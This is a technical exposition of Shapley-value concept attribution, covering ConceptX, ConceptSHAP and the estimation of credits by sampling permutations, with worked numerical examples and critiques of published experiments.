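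This took about four minutes per ImageNet photograph, compared with 36 seconds for a plain linear surrogate. To compare the explanations, Sun and colleagues started with a fully masked image, uncovered its segments from most to least important, and measured the area under the curve of the class probability. If the ranking is good, the probability rises early. The surrogate with the copied layer scored 81.78 out of 100, and the linear one scored 78.11. The gap was wider on a second collection, COCO, at 87.08 to 74.86. Without the copied layer, the ImageNet score fell to 50.40.

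These results support using the surrogate in place of ResNet-50 on masked images. They cannot show that a masked image approximates well an image without the object, because the test applies the same masks as the value function. For example, a mask with the outline of a dog may still suggest a dog.

Hiding parts of an image also limits what can count as a concept, because an analyst cannot mask "striped" without masking the zebra too. Each segment belongs to a single image and has no name until someone looks at it. Readers do seem to like segments. Six graduate students compared explanations from eight methods, and a majority agreed on a favorite for 184 images. They chose the segments for 137 of those.

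### Rewriting a text

An analyst can delete words from a text much as she would mask segments of an image, but the result is often ungrammatical. Substituting other words preserves the grammar, but she must again decide what to fill in.

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) studies this problem with the film review "plot is fun but confusing", which a language model classified as negative. In Lu's reference ranking, "plot" is the second-strongest reason for that classification. Conditional filling chooses words that fit the rest of the sentence, and some of them push the model further towards "negative" than "plot" does. The model gives "script is fun but vague" a 0.82 probability of being negative and "plot is fun but vague" 0.71, so adding "plot" here appears to make the review less negative. Filling with random words also gave "plot" and "but" the wrong ranks in most of Lu's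 trials.

Lu recommends substitutes that carry no information about the label, so that the probability of "negative" given the substitute equals the overall probability of "negative". The reference ranking is open to question because researchers in language processing proposed several rankings, and Lu chose among them by testing how the model responded.

ConceptX, the method in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, treats only the content words of a prompt (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) as concepts. It can credit the word "polite", but not the politeness of a letter that never uses the word.

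ConceptX can handle the words outside a coalition in three ways. It can delete them. It can have GPT-4o mini replace them with neutral words that fit the sentence, so that "describe the qualities of a leader" becomes something like "mention the aspects of an individual". Or it can replace them with antonyms from a database, using random words where the database has none.

Replacement words meant to be neutral sometimes still carry sentiment. In the review "lend some dignity to a dumb story", GPT-4o mini replaced "dumb" with "silly", and in another it replaced "unfunny" with "uninteresting". Such swaps leave much of the criticism in place, so the original word may seem to contribute little. Antonyms are less ambiguous, but they change the marginal contribution to the difference between a word and its opposite, rather than between a word and its absence.

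### The choice of comparison text

The similarity score that ConceptX assigns to a coalition depends on a chosen text t:

v(S) = cos(e(r_S), e(t)).

Here r_S is the chatbot's response to the prompt with only the words in S left intact, and e is a small language model that turns a text into a vector of 384 numbers. The cosine is near 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, which usually means the texts have similar content.

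The credit depends heavily on t, even when the chatbot and prompt stay the same. One example prompt is "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO." If t is the chatbot's original response, words get credit for keeping the answer as it was. If t is a deliberately stereotyped answer, in which the CEO must always look polished and put others first, words get credit for moving the response towards the stereotype. If t is just the word "woman", they get credit for moving the response closer to that word.

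In a test on 240 prompts that each stated a gender, ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half the cases for each of the three chatbots tested. TokenSHAP, which credits every token, did so in fewer than 10%. The gender word came first almost twice as often when the comparison text was "woman" or "man" as when it was the original response.

This makes the gender word easier to find but does not prove that the responses are biased, because a response that merely refers to the CEO as "she" may also move closer to "woman". The task was also harder for TokenSHAP because it ranked the gender word against function words that ConceptX leaves out.

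A second experiment checked whether the top-ranked word carries the sentiment of a film review. The developers removed that word and measured how far the predicted probability of the original sentiment changed. According to the abstract, ConceptX shifts sentiment by 0.252, against 0.131 for random edits. The full results give a less flattering comparison:

| How the word was chosen | Gemma-3-4B | Mistral-7B |
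|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.132 | 0.133 |
| ConceptX, deletion | 0.281 | 0.247 |
| ConceptX, neutral words | 0.252 | 0.253 |
| ConceptX, antonyms | 0.297 | 0.232 |
| ConceptX, neutral words, sentiment as comparison text | 0.193 | 0.227 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.333 | 0.236 |
| Asking GPT-4o mini for the word | 0.417 | 0.417 |

The figure of 0.252 is for neutral replacement with Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. Deletion, antonyms and TokenSHAP all did better with that model. The developers attribute TokenSHAP's lead to words such as "not" and "without", which ConceptX does not count as concepts. Asking GPT-4o mini which word mattered most beat every Shapley method on both Gemma and Mistral. A separate classifier measured the sentiment of the edited reviews, so a large shift in sentiment shows that ConceptX found an emotive word, but not necessarily that either model depended on it.

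Using the sentiment itself as the comparison text reduced the shift, although using the gender had helped in the earlier test. A targeted comparison text also did worse on prompts designed to obtain harmful answers from Mistral-7B, which succeeded 46.3% of the time. Removing the word that ConceptX ranked highest cut this rate to 28.1% when scoring used neutral replacement words and the original response as the comparison text, but only to 31.5% when the comparison text was "harmful". Scoring with plain deletion cut the rate further, to 24.2%, while removing a random word cut it to 38.3%.

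## ConceptSHAP: dividing the accuracy that concepts can recover

ConceptSHAP changes the activations of a layer inside the network, whereas masking a segment or deleting a word changes the input. It keeps only the layer's scores for a coalition of concepts, reconstructs the activations from those scores, and runs the rest of the network on the result. The coalition's value is the fraction of the network's above-chance accuracy that remains.

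Earlier methods rated concepts one at a time, but ten concepts can each rate highly and still not be enough together to predict what the network will do. Yeh and colleagues therefore wanted to rate whole sets of concepts. They call a set complete if its concept scores alone are enough to recover the network's predictions.

### From activations to scores and back

The method cuts the network in two at a chosen layer. The first half turns an input into activations, and the second half, h, turns the activations into a probability for each class. In VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the fifth convolutional layer produces a 7-by-7 grid with 512 numbers at each position. Each position responds to a 164-by-164-pixel square of a 224-by-224 image, so the squares overlap heavily. Yeh and colleagues call such a piece of the input a part, which in a film review is ten consecutive words.

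A concept is a direction in the space of one part's activations. The direction and the activations both have length 1, so their dot product measures how closely they align. Suppose one part of a review has dot products of 0.64, 0.48, 0.10 and −0.20 with four concepts. A low product means only that the part does not resemble the concept, so the method sets every product below a threshold to zero. The threshold for the film reviews is 0.3, which leaves 0.64, 0.48, 0 and 0. The method then rescales these numbers so that their squares add to 1, which gives 0.8, 0.6, 0 and 0.

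Each concept gets a score for every part, so the scores also show where in the input the concept appears. With four concepts, the 25,088 activations in VGG-16's layer would be reduced to 196 scores. The second half of the network takes activations as input, so a small network g, with 500 hidden units, maps the scores back to activations.

Yeh and colleagues train g but leave h unchanged, instead of training a new network to predict the labels directly from the scores. They say they keep h because the result then depends on the model under study, and because training g alone takes much less computation.

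This ties the result to the network only loosely. Suppose a network recognises squirrels by their tails and ignores the background, but most of the photographed squirrels sit on grass. During training, g can learn to translate a high grass score into the activations that a squirrel's tail would produce. The second half of the network then outputs "squirrel", and grass appears to recover accuracy that the network never got from it. In *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations*, Kumar (2026) makes the related criticism that evaluations of methods that discover their own concepts use complex surrogates, which can make an explanation look faithful even if it does not clearly lead to the model's output.

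### The completeness score

Let a(S) be the highest accuracy that any choice of g can reach from the scores of the concepts in S, a(f) the accuracy of the original network, and r the accuracy of random guessing. The completeness score is

η(S) = [a(S) − r] / [a(f) − r].

Subtracting r, the accuracy of guessing, in the numerator gives useless concepts a score of zero. The film-review network is right about 90% of the time and a guess is right half the time, so without any subtraction, concepts that carry no information would score 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. Subtracting r in the denominator as well gives a score of 1 to concepts that recover all of the network's accuracy. If r were subtracted only in the numerator, those concepts would score 0.4/0.9 = 0.44. The subtractions matter less in another experiment with 50 kinds of animal, where a guess is right about 2% of the time. Concepts that reached 45%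 accuracy there would score 0.49 with the subtractions and 0.50 without them.

The completeness score measures how accurately the concepts predict the true label, although the aim is to explain the network. The four concepts found in the film reviews have a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 88.8% (0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4). The network misclassifies about 10% of the reviews, and the prediction from the concepts misclassifies about 11.2%. The two disagree on only 1.2% of reviews if their mistakes overlap as much as possible, but on 21.2% if their mistakes never overlap. The completeness score is the same in both cases, even though the concepts would describe the network much better in the first. Measuring agreement with the network's decisions would distinguish the two cases.

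Accuracy is also hard to train on. A small change to g usually leaves every predicted class the same, so accuracy doesn't show how to improve g. Yeh and colleagues therefore train g to raise the log probability of the correct label, then use accuracy to calculate the score.

### Credit when only the full set works

The exclusive-or model described earlier shows why it can help to score sets of concepts. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess, so her accuracy is 50% and that set scores (0.5 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0. Every set scores 0 except the full set, which scores 1.

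A concept therefore makes a non-zero marginal contribution only when it joins all the others. The coalition form weights that contribution by (m − 1)! 0! / m! = 1/m, so each concept's credit is 1/m.

Kim and colleagues score a concept by how the output responds to a small step along the concept's direction. Yeh and colleagues point out that this assumes a roughly linear relationship, so the score may miss concepts like these. A conference reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' paper called the example pathological, because some of the concepts usually provide partial information. The reviewer also worried that the concepts would be hard to find in such a case. A search that had found all but one of the directions would score no better than one that had found none.

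### Finding the concepts

ConceptSHAP can divide credit among any set of concept directions, but Yeh and colleagues also propose a way to find them. Their algorithm adjusts the directions and g together to maximise

log probability of the correct label + λ₁ × coherence − λ₂ × overlap.

Coherence is the average similarity between a concept and the parts of the training inputs that resemble it most. Overlap is the average similarity between pairs of concepts. The first term favours directions that help predict the labels, and the other two favour directions that a person can recognise and tell apart. Yeh and colleagues suggest making λ₁ and λ₂ as large as possible while keeping completeness high, usually above 0.95, so high completeness is partly a result of tuning.

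A high completeness score does not guarantee that people will understand the concepts. If a set is complete but its concepts make no sense to anyone, the network's output may depend on properties that are hard to explain.

The search was tested on artificial images that could contain any of 15 shapes, each present with probability one half. Every image had 15 yes-or-no labels, which depended only on the first five shapes. One label recorded whether shape 3 was present, for example, and another was the exclusive-or of shapes 2 and 3. A network trained on 48,000 of these images reached an accuracy of 0.999. Five labels involved an exclusive-or, but every relevant shape also affected simpler labels, so the search could make progress before it had found all five shapes.

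Twenty graduate students then judged the concepts that different methods had found. For each concept, a student looked at the ten image parts closest to it and picked the shape they had in common. Each student judged two methods, which gave eight students per method. Students identified all five relevant shapes with the new algorithm. They identified an average of 3.9 with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, 3.8 with k-means, which groups similar activations, and 3.0 with ACE, an earlier method that groups similar pieces of images.

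The new algorithm had an advantage over principal component analysis and k-means because only it used the labels. The experiment tested only whether the search found the right shapes. Yeh and colleagues report no check of the credit, although they could have done one because the rules behind the labels are known. Shape 3 should get all the credit for the label that records its presence, and shapes 2 and 3 should each get half the credit for the label given by their exclusive-or.

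### Animals and per-class credit

The second experiment used photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 26,905 for training and 2,965 for evaluation. The network, Inception-V3, classified 90% of the test images correctly. Removing near-duplicates left 53 concepts.

Many of these concepts matter for several animals. Concept 7, whose closest image parts show grass, is important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to the prairie in the photographs. Squirrels, rabbits and weasels share concept 8, an oval head with large, round black eyes. The credit for grass could mean that the network relies on backgrounds, but it could also arise because g turns a background clue into activations for an animal, as in the squirrel example above.

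The list of concepts depends on which layer of the network the analyst uses. At the layer Yeh and colleagues chose, each part covered 127 by 127 pixels, about half the width of the image. One layer earlier, each part covered 95 by 95 pixels, and the concepts were smaller, such as eyes instead of whole heads. They advise starting near the output and moving back until the user is happy with the layer. One reviewer of the paper found this extremely subjective.

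They also showed ten people four image parts for a concept and asked them to choose a fifth from three options. They tested three concepts per method, which gave 30 answers for each method. People chose correctly 73.3% of the time for the new algorithm, 60% for k-means and 26.7% for principal component analysis. The new algorithm led k-means by four answers (22 against 18), and guessing would produce about ten correct answers.

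To find which concepts matter for one kind of animal, Yeh and colleagues define a completeness score for each class j:

ηⱼ(S) = [aⱼ(S) − rⱼ] / [a(f) − r].

Here aⱼ(S) and rⱼ are the recovered accuracy and the chance accuracy for images of class j only. The denominator still covers all the images. ConceptSHAP then divides ηⱼ among the concepts using the same Shapley formula.

Suppose a dataset contains 60 rabbits and 40 weasels, the network is right 90% of the time overall, and chance is 50% for each animal. If the concepts recover an accuracy of 95% on rabbits and 75% on weasels, the class scores are (0.95 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 1.125 and (0.75 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.625. The rabbit score exceeds 1 because its numerator uses the recovered accuracy on rabbits alone, while its denominator uses the network's accuracy on both animals. The average of the two scores, weighted by the number of images,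 is 0.6 × 1.125 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.925. This equals the global score, because the overall recovered accuracy is 87% and (0.87 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.925.

The axioms imply that a concept's global credit is also the weighted average of its class credits. If grass gets 0.30 for rabbits and −0.05 for weasels, its global credit is 0.6 × 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.16. A class credit can be negative because each class score is computed only on images that truly belong to the class. If grass makes the prediction "rabbit" more likely for every image, it improves accuracy on rabbits but causes mistakes on weasels.

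For each animal, Yeh and colleagues show the three concepts with the highest class credit among those whose example images resemble the concept closely enough. The published gallery can therefore leave out a concept that gets a lot of credit but is hard to illustrate.

### Four concepts in film reviews

In the third experiment, a four-layer network classified film reviews as positive or negative, with 37,500 reviews for training and 12,500 for testing. The researchers found four concepts, two mostly negative and two mostly positive.

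To check that the concepts influence the network, Yeh and colleagues took five phrases at random from the 500 closest to a concept and added them to the end of every test review. For concept 1, one of the 500 phrases was "wasting my time with a comment but this movie". They then recorded the average prediction, where lower means more negative. The average was 0.516 before they added anything.

| Concept | Frequent words | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction with added phrases |
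|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, even, never | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | love, good, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfect, hilarious | 0.141 | 0.678 |

A reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues had asked for a control, since any added text might change the network's prediction. In the published version's control, adding five random sentences moved the average prediction only to 0.498. All four concepts move it further, and in the expected direction.

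Phrases typical of concept 1 lower the average by 0.413, and those typical of concept 2 lower it by 0.152, yet concept 2 has the higher ConceptSHAP value. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 may contribute more to completeness because it is better at detecting weakly negative text that concept 1 does not explain well, but they do not test this.

In an invented example, a surrogate classifies 100 reviews, half of them negative, and calls a review negative if it contains any concept in the coalition. Harsh phrases appear in 20 of the negative reviews and mild complaints in 30, with ten reviews containing both. No positive review contains either. Harsh phrases alone raise accuracy by 20 points, mild complaints alone by 30, and the two together by 40. The Shapley values are therefore 15 for harsh phrases and 25 for mild complaints. A harsh phrase might move the network's output much further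 than a mild complaint, but accuracy depends only on how many reviews are classified correctly.

The two positive concepts show the same reversal, which the researchers do not discuss. Phrases typical of concept 4 raise the average prediction by 0.162, about twice as much as those typical of concept 3, but concept 4 gets less credit. These credits are therefore not a reliable guide to what would change the network's output. AI Singapore's *HI-Concept*, a later method tested on the same collection of reviews, instead looks for concepts whose removal greatly changes the output.

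### Computing the values

The definition uses the best g for each coalition, so a literal calculation requires retraining g for every coalition. Yeh and colleagues do not say whether they did this, only that they used Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's regression method. Kernel SHAP evaluates a number of coalitions, then fits a linear regression that predicts a coalition's value from the concepts it contains, weighting the coalitions so that the coefficients estimate the Shapley values.

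The four film-review concepts form only 16 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all. With 53 animal concepts, Yeh and colleagues must have sampled coalitions, but they do not give the sample size. Finding these concepts and calculating their credits took about three hours on a single graphics processor. If retraining g took one minute, they could have evaluated at most 180 coalitions in that time, which is few for estimating 53 values.

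They may instead have kept the g trained on the full set and entered zeros for the missing concepts. That would be faster, but it can change the credit. If two concepts carry the same information, a fixed g may rely on just one of them, and that concept then gets all the credit for the information. Retraining g for each coalition splits the credit equally between the two.

The rescaling step also affects small coalitions. In the earlier example, two concepts had scores of 0.8 and 0.6 in one part of a review. If the analyst drops the second concept before rescaling, the score of the first rises to 1. A concept on its own would score 1 in any part where it passes the threshold, so the calculation would lose the difference between weak and strong resemblance.

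The published credits for the four film-review concepts are 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141, which add up to 0.901. Under the efficiency axiom, they should total 0.97, the completeness of the four concepts. Yeh and colleagues don't explain the difference. Rounding could account for less than 0.01 of it. Sampling is also an unlikely cause, because Kernel SHAP in its usual form forces the credits to add up to the value of the full set minus the value of the empty coalition.

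The missing 0.069 may be due to the empty coalition having a value of about 0.07 instead of zero. This would mean an accuracy of almost 53% with no concepts, which would be odd if positive and negative reviews were equally common. Alternatively, the credits and the completeness score may have come from different versions of g. The missing amount is more than twice the gap of 0.026 between concepts 1 and 2, so the higher credit for concept 2 could be an artefact of the calculation rather than a result of mild complaints.

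## Estimating the values by sampling permutations

Averaging over a random sample of permutations gives an estimate of the Shapley values, and the analyst can calculate how far off it is likely to be.

### The algorithm

1. Put the m concepts in a random order, with every order equally likely.
2. Start from the empty coalition, whose value is zero, and add the concepts one at a time in that order.
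3. After each addition, compute v for the enlarged coalition. Record the change in v as the contribution of the concept just added.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for n orders, drawing each one independently of the others, so that an order may come up twice.
5. Average the n contributions recorded for each concept.

One order takes m evaluations of v and gives a contribution for every concept. For 20 concepts, 100 orders take 2,000 evaluations, compared with more than a million for the exact calculation.

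*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 1960 report in which Mann and Shapley used random sampling to study the electoral college. The usual reference today is *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (Castro, Gómez and Tejada, 2009), which analysed the method with sampling theory. "Polynomial" means that the amount of computation does not double with every added player, as it does in the exact calculation.

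Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, adapted the method to output attribution. Under independent filling, an exact calculation averages over orders and over the background cases that supply the missing values. They sample both at once. To estimate the credit of one feature, they draw a random order and a random background case, then build two inputs. Both take the explained case's values for the features that come before the chosen one, and the background case's values for those after it. The inputs differ only in the chosen feature, and the difference between the model's two outputs is one sample of that feature's credit.

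In experiments on small datasets, about a thousand draws per feature gave a reasonably low error. With two model runs per draw, 20 concepts would take 40,000 runs. Scoring every coalition against 100 background cases would take about 105 million runs.

The same averaging works when each coalition needs a newly trained model. Brandsæter and Glad (2020) use it in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* to credit parts of a training dataset, training a model on each coalition of parts.

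### Unbiased estimates and exact totals

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is the Shapley value. A concept's Shapley value is its expected contribution in one random order, and averaging the contributions from n random orders reduces the spread without changing the expected value.

The credits from any single order also add up to the right total. If the order is A, B, C, they are

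[v(A) − v(none)] + [v(AB) − v(A)] + [v(ABC) − v(AB)] = v(ABC) − v(none).

When the credits from one order are summed, every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The total is therefore correct however few orders the analyst draws, and she can't use it to check how the credit is divided among the concepts. In the animal example, the orders A, B, C and A, C, B give average credits of 40, 15 and 25 for A, B and C. These add up to the correct total of 80 but rank lighting (C) above stripes (B), whereas the exact values of 43.3, 23.3 and 13.3 rank stripes higher.

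Štrumbelj and Kononenko sample orders separately for each feature. Because the features don't share the same orders, the estimates add up to the right total only approximately.

### The standard error

How far an estimate is likely to miss depends on how much a concept's contribution varies from one order to the next. Over the six orders of the animal example, C contributes 30, 20, 30, 0, 0 and 0 points. The mean is 13.3 and the variance is

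(30² + 20² + 30²)/6 − 13.3² = 188.9,

so the standard deviation is 13.7 points. The standard error of an average of n independent draws is the standard deviation divided by the square root of n. A standard error of one point therefore takes about 189 draws, and half a point takes about 756.

Sampling is unnecessary here because evaluating all eight coalitions gives the exact answer. But the formula does not depend on the number of concepts. If a concept in a set of 50 had contributions with the same spread, 189 orders would estimate its credit just as precisely, although each order would take 50 evaluations instead of three.

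A concept's contribution varies between permutations only because it depends on which concepts are already present. If each concept's contribution were the same for every coalition, one permutation would give the exact Shapley values. Estimating the values takes more permutations when concepts duplicate or depend on one another.

### Choosing the number of orders in advance

Before sampling, the analyst does not know the standard deviation, but she may know the range within which every contribution must fall. Hoeffding's inequality turns a range into a guarantee. If n independent draws all lie in an interval of width r, the probability that their average misses the expected value by ε or more is at most

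2 exp(−2nε²/r²).

To make this probability at most δ, she sets the expression equal to δ and solves for n:

n ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

In *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022) give this rule for sampled Shapley values, which they say commercial services such as Google Cloud also use.

Chebyshev's inequality gives a different guarantee, from the variance σ² instead of the range. *Sensitivity Analysis on Policy-Augmented Graphical Hybrid Models with Shapley Value Estimation* (2024) derives the number of draws as σ²/(δε²). If the analyst is willing to assume that the average of many draws is approximately normally distributed, she needs only 1.96²σ²/ε² draws for 95% confidence. To estimate C's credit to within two points at that confidence, the rules require very different numbers of orders:

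| Rule | What the analyst must know | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | contributions lie between 0 and 80 | 2,952 |
| Chebyshev | variance is 188.9 | 945 |
| Hoeffding | contributions lie between 0 and 30 | 415 |
| Normal approximation | variance is 188.9 | 182 |

These numbers concern one concept. With m concepts, the probability that at least one estimate misses by ε or more is no greater than the sum of the m separate probabilities, or 2m exp(−2nε²/r²). This holds even though the concepts share the same orders. The rule becomes

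n ≥ r² ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

Suppose 20 concepts have contributions between 0 and 1, and all 20 estimates must be within 0.02 of the exact values with 95% confidence. This gives ln(2 × 20/0.05) / (2 × 0.02²) = 6.685/0.0008, or 8,356 orders. At 20 evaluations per order, that is about 167,000 evaluations. With 40 concepts the number of orders rises only to 9,223, but each order takes twice as many evaluations.

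Sampling makes little sense for a set as small as ten concepts, because the same rule requires 7,490 orders, or 74,900 evaluations, while the exact calculation needs only 1,024.

A range of 0 to 1 also assumes that adding a concept never lowers v, but it can on fresh data because the concept may add mostly noise. If contributions can fall anywhere between −1 and 1, r doubles and the required number of orders quadruples to about 33,400. R-squared on fresh data has no lower limit, so an analyst using it has no range to enter.

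### Why fewer orders usually suffice

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which a concept contributes 0 in half the orders and 1 in the other half. Few concepts can vary that much when 20 of them share a total of at most 1, because their average credit is at most 0.05. If each concept's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.05, the same joint guarantee takes about 58 orders, or 1,160 evaluations, under the normal approximation.

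In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's setting, a draw lies between −1 and 1, so its variance is at most 1. At that variance, bringing 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the exact values takes about 65,000 draws per feature. They measured the actual variances across 23 datasets and several kinds of model. The highest for any feature was 0.44, which would cut the number of draws to about 29,000. For most of the real datasets, the highest was between 0.16 and 0.25. Models that had learned little from their data needed few draws because their outputs hardly varied.

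In *From Points to Coalitions*, Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025) treat groups of training examples as the players and say that 256 orders suffice in practice. Their error bound does not justify that number. With ten players and their most favourable constants, it guarantees only that all the errors are below about 0.43, on a measure of model quality that runs from 0 to 1. If 256 orders are enough, it is because the contributions vary much less than the bound allows.

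*Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) points out that a concept's contribution in a single order can be far larger than its Shapley value. In the exclusive-or model with 20 concepts, a concept with a Shapley value of 0.05 contributes 1 when it comes last and 0 otherwise. In 58 orders, there is a 5% chance that a given concept never comes last. The analyst would then record 58 zeros and estimate its credit as zero, with a standard error of zero. This model would need about 1,100 orders rather than 58, which is still far fewer than 8,356.

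### Confidence intervals and stopping

After n orders, a 95% confidence interval for one concept is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The analyst calculates the standard error from the concept's contributions in those orders, and can update it after each order without storing them all. For 20 intervals to all hold at once with 95% confidence, she would use about 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96.

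Checking the intervals after each order and stopping once they are all narrow enough is risky, because the analyst is most likely to stop when the measured spread happens to be too low. In the exclusive-or example, most concepts have contributed only zeros after five orders, so their intervals have zero width. Setting a minimum number of orders reduces this risk. It is safer to estimate the standard deviations from a pilot sample, use them to fix the number of orders, and then draw a new set of orders.

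Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, keep the total number of draws fixed and decide where to spend them. They begin with a minimum number of draws for each feature. Each further draw goes to the feature whose expected error it would reduce most. For squared error, that is the feature with the largest value of

σᵢ²/nᵢ − σᵢ²/(nᵢ + 1),

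where σᵢ² is the variance measured so far and nᵢ the number of draws already taken.

In the animal example, the variances of A, B and C are 155.6, 55.6 and 188.9. With 300 draws in total, the rule would assign about 111 to A, 66 to B and 122 to C. The expected sum of the squared errors would fall from 4.0, with 100 draws each, to 3.8. This small gain requires twice as many evaluations. Separate draws take two evaluations each, or 600 in total, while 100 complete orders supply 100 draws for every concept with 300 evaluations. The rule is worth using when a few concepts vary far more than the rest, or when evaluations are so fast that doubling their number doesn't matter.

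### Reusing coalitions already scored

Different orders often produce the same coalitions. The full set occurs in every order, and the coalition containing only a given concept occurs in one order out of m. If the analyst stores every value of v she computes, she can look up a repeated coalition instead of scoring it again.

Parafita and colleagues work out how much this saves. A coalition of s concepts occurs in a random order with probability 1/C(m, s), where C(m, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The chance that none of n orders has passed through it is therefore

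(1 − 1/C(m, s))ⁿ.

Adding up each coalition's chance of occurring at least once gives the expected number of coalitions to score. For 20 concepts and 8,356 orders, this is about 95,000, so storing the scores avoids over 40% of the 167,000 evaluations. With only 58 orders, the reduction is smaller, from 1,160 evaluations to about 1,000. Very small and very large coalitions recur often, but there are 184,756 coalitions of ten concepts, so a short run rarely includes the same one twice.

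With a small set of concepts, the stored values may eventually cover every coalition. The analyst should then stop sampling permutations and use the stored values in the coalition form of the Shapley formula, which removes the sampling error.

### When a difference in rank is noise

Readers of a concept ranking tend to look at the order of the concepts more than at their values. Comparing separate confidence intervals for two concepts is a poor way to judge whether their order is reliable, because both estimates come from the same permutations. The contributions in each permutation also add up to a fixed total, so when one concept gets more, others must get less. It is better to subtract one concept's contribution from the other's within each permutation and calculate the standard error of the mean difference.

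In the animal example, B's contribution minus C's is −20, 0, 0, 30, 20 and 30 over the six orders. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 18.3. Treating the two contributions as independent would underestimate the standard deviation as 15.6. At least 14 sampled orders are needed for the expected difference of 10 points to be twice its standard error. A single sampled order ranks C above B one time in six and ties them one time in three.

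Ranking concepts with similar credits takes many more orders. If two concepts among 20 differ by 0.005 and the standard deviation of their difference is 0.07, about 800 orders are needed to make the gap twice its standard error. Even the guarantee from 8,356 orders only puts each estimate within 0.02 of the exact value. It can therefore confirm a ranking only where the estimates differ by at least 0.04, which is large compared with an average credit of 0.05 or less. Among the 190 pairs that 20 concepts form, a few will also differ by two standard errors by chance, even if the credits are equal. It is better to report a tie when the data can't separate two concepts.

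Such errors may not matter much when choosing a short list of concepts. Xiao and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within ε of its exact value, the total Shapley value of the k concepts with the highest estimates is at most 2kε below the best possible total for k concepts. For three concepts and an ε of 0.02, the loss is at most 0.12. This bound applies to the loss in Shapley value, and the loss in accuracy can differ, as it did in the animal example.

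### Errors that more orders cannot remove

Sampling more orders brings the estimate closer to the exact Shapley value of the measured v. But the measured v contains errors, because the analyst uses a limited number of test cases and training a surrogate can involve chance.

*Finite test data* adds error even when the analyst evaluates every coalition. Accuracy is an average over the test photographs, so by the additivity axiom, a concept's credit is the average of its credits on the individual photographs. Suppose there are 500 photographs and C's credit varies between them with a standard deviation of 35 points. The standard error from the test data is then 35/√500, or 1.6 points. Sampling 189 orders adds a standard error of one point, which makes the combined error √(1.6² + 1²) = 1.9 points. Sampling a hundred times as many orders would reduce the combined error only to 1.6 points, and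 reducing it further would take more photographs.

Jia and Pei (*Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, 2026) separate these two errors for a related problem, in which organisations such as hospitals share random batches of their records and receive credit for the model trained on them. In their numerical example, three players each supply data twice, and two random orders are drawn for each round. Player 3 has the highest credit in the first round, with 4.5 against 2.0 for player 2. In the second round, player 2 leads player 3 by 3.5 to 2.5. With so few orders, the change could come from the data or from the orders. Jia and Pei show that the variance between rounds measures the effect of the data alone only if the credits within each round are exact. Otherwise, it also includes the error from sampling orders.

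An analyst can run a similar check on concept credits by resampling her test set with replacement and recalculating the credits on each new set. If she also draws new orders of the concepts each time, the spread of the credits will include both the error from the limited test set and the error from sampling orders.

*Randomness in refitting* arises when training the same surrogate twice gives different results, for example because a neural network starts from random weights. Ordinary linear regression doesn't have this problem. Sampling more orders averages out the training noise, along with the noise from the orders, if the analyst retrains the surrogate every time a coalition comes up. If she instead stores the first value of v for each coalition, she reuses its error in every later order.

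Suppose that retraining changes each surrogate's accuracy by a standard deviation of 1.5 points, independently for each coalition. In the animal example, C's credit would then have a standard error of one point, even after an exact calculation from one trained surrogate per coalition. Training each surrogate several times and storing the average accuracy reduces this error, and four trainings would halve it. If that takes too much computation, it is best to start with the full set and the single concepts, because they recur most often and their errors affect the credits most.

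Training one surrogate and using it with filled-in scores avoids differences in training between coalitions, but that training may still have involved chance. The analyst can detect this only by training another surrogate and dividing the credit again.

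## Getting accurate values from fewer evaluations

When an analyst draws orders independently, a concept may by chance join late more often than early, especially in a small sample. She can reduce the resulting error without more evaluations by balancing how often each concept joins early and late, or by using each coalition to estimate every concept's credit.

### Reversed orders

The simplest way to balance the sample is to use each random order together with its reverse. In the animal example, this groups the six orders into three pairs. C, the lighting, contributes as follows:

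| Pair of orders | C adds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and C, B, A | 30 and 0 | 15 |
| A, C, B and B, C, A | 20 and 0 | 10 |
| B, A, C and C, A, B | 30 and 0 | 15 |

The pair averages have a variance of 5.6, compared with 94.4 for the average of two independent orders. A standard error of one point therefore requires only six pairs, or 12 orders, instead of about 189 independent orders.

Interaction terms explain the improvement. The term for two concepts goes to whichever joins second. In the reversed order the other one joins second, so on average each gets half, as in the Shapley value. The only remaining error comes from the 10-point term for all three concepts, which goes to the last to join. Averaged over an order and its reverse, the first and last concepts get 5 points each and the middle one gets nothing, while the Shapley value gives each of the three 3.3 points.

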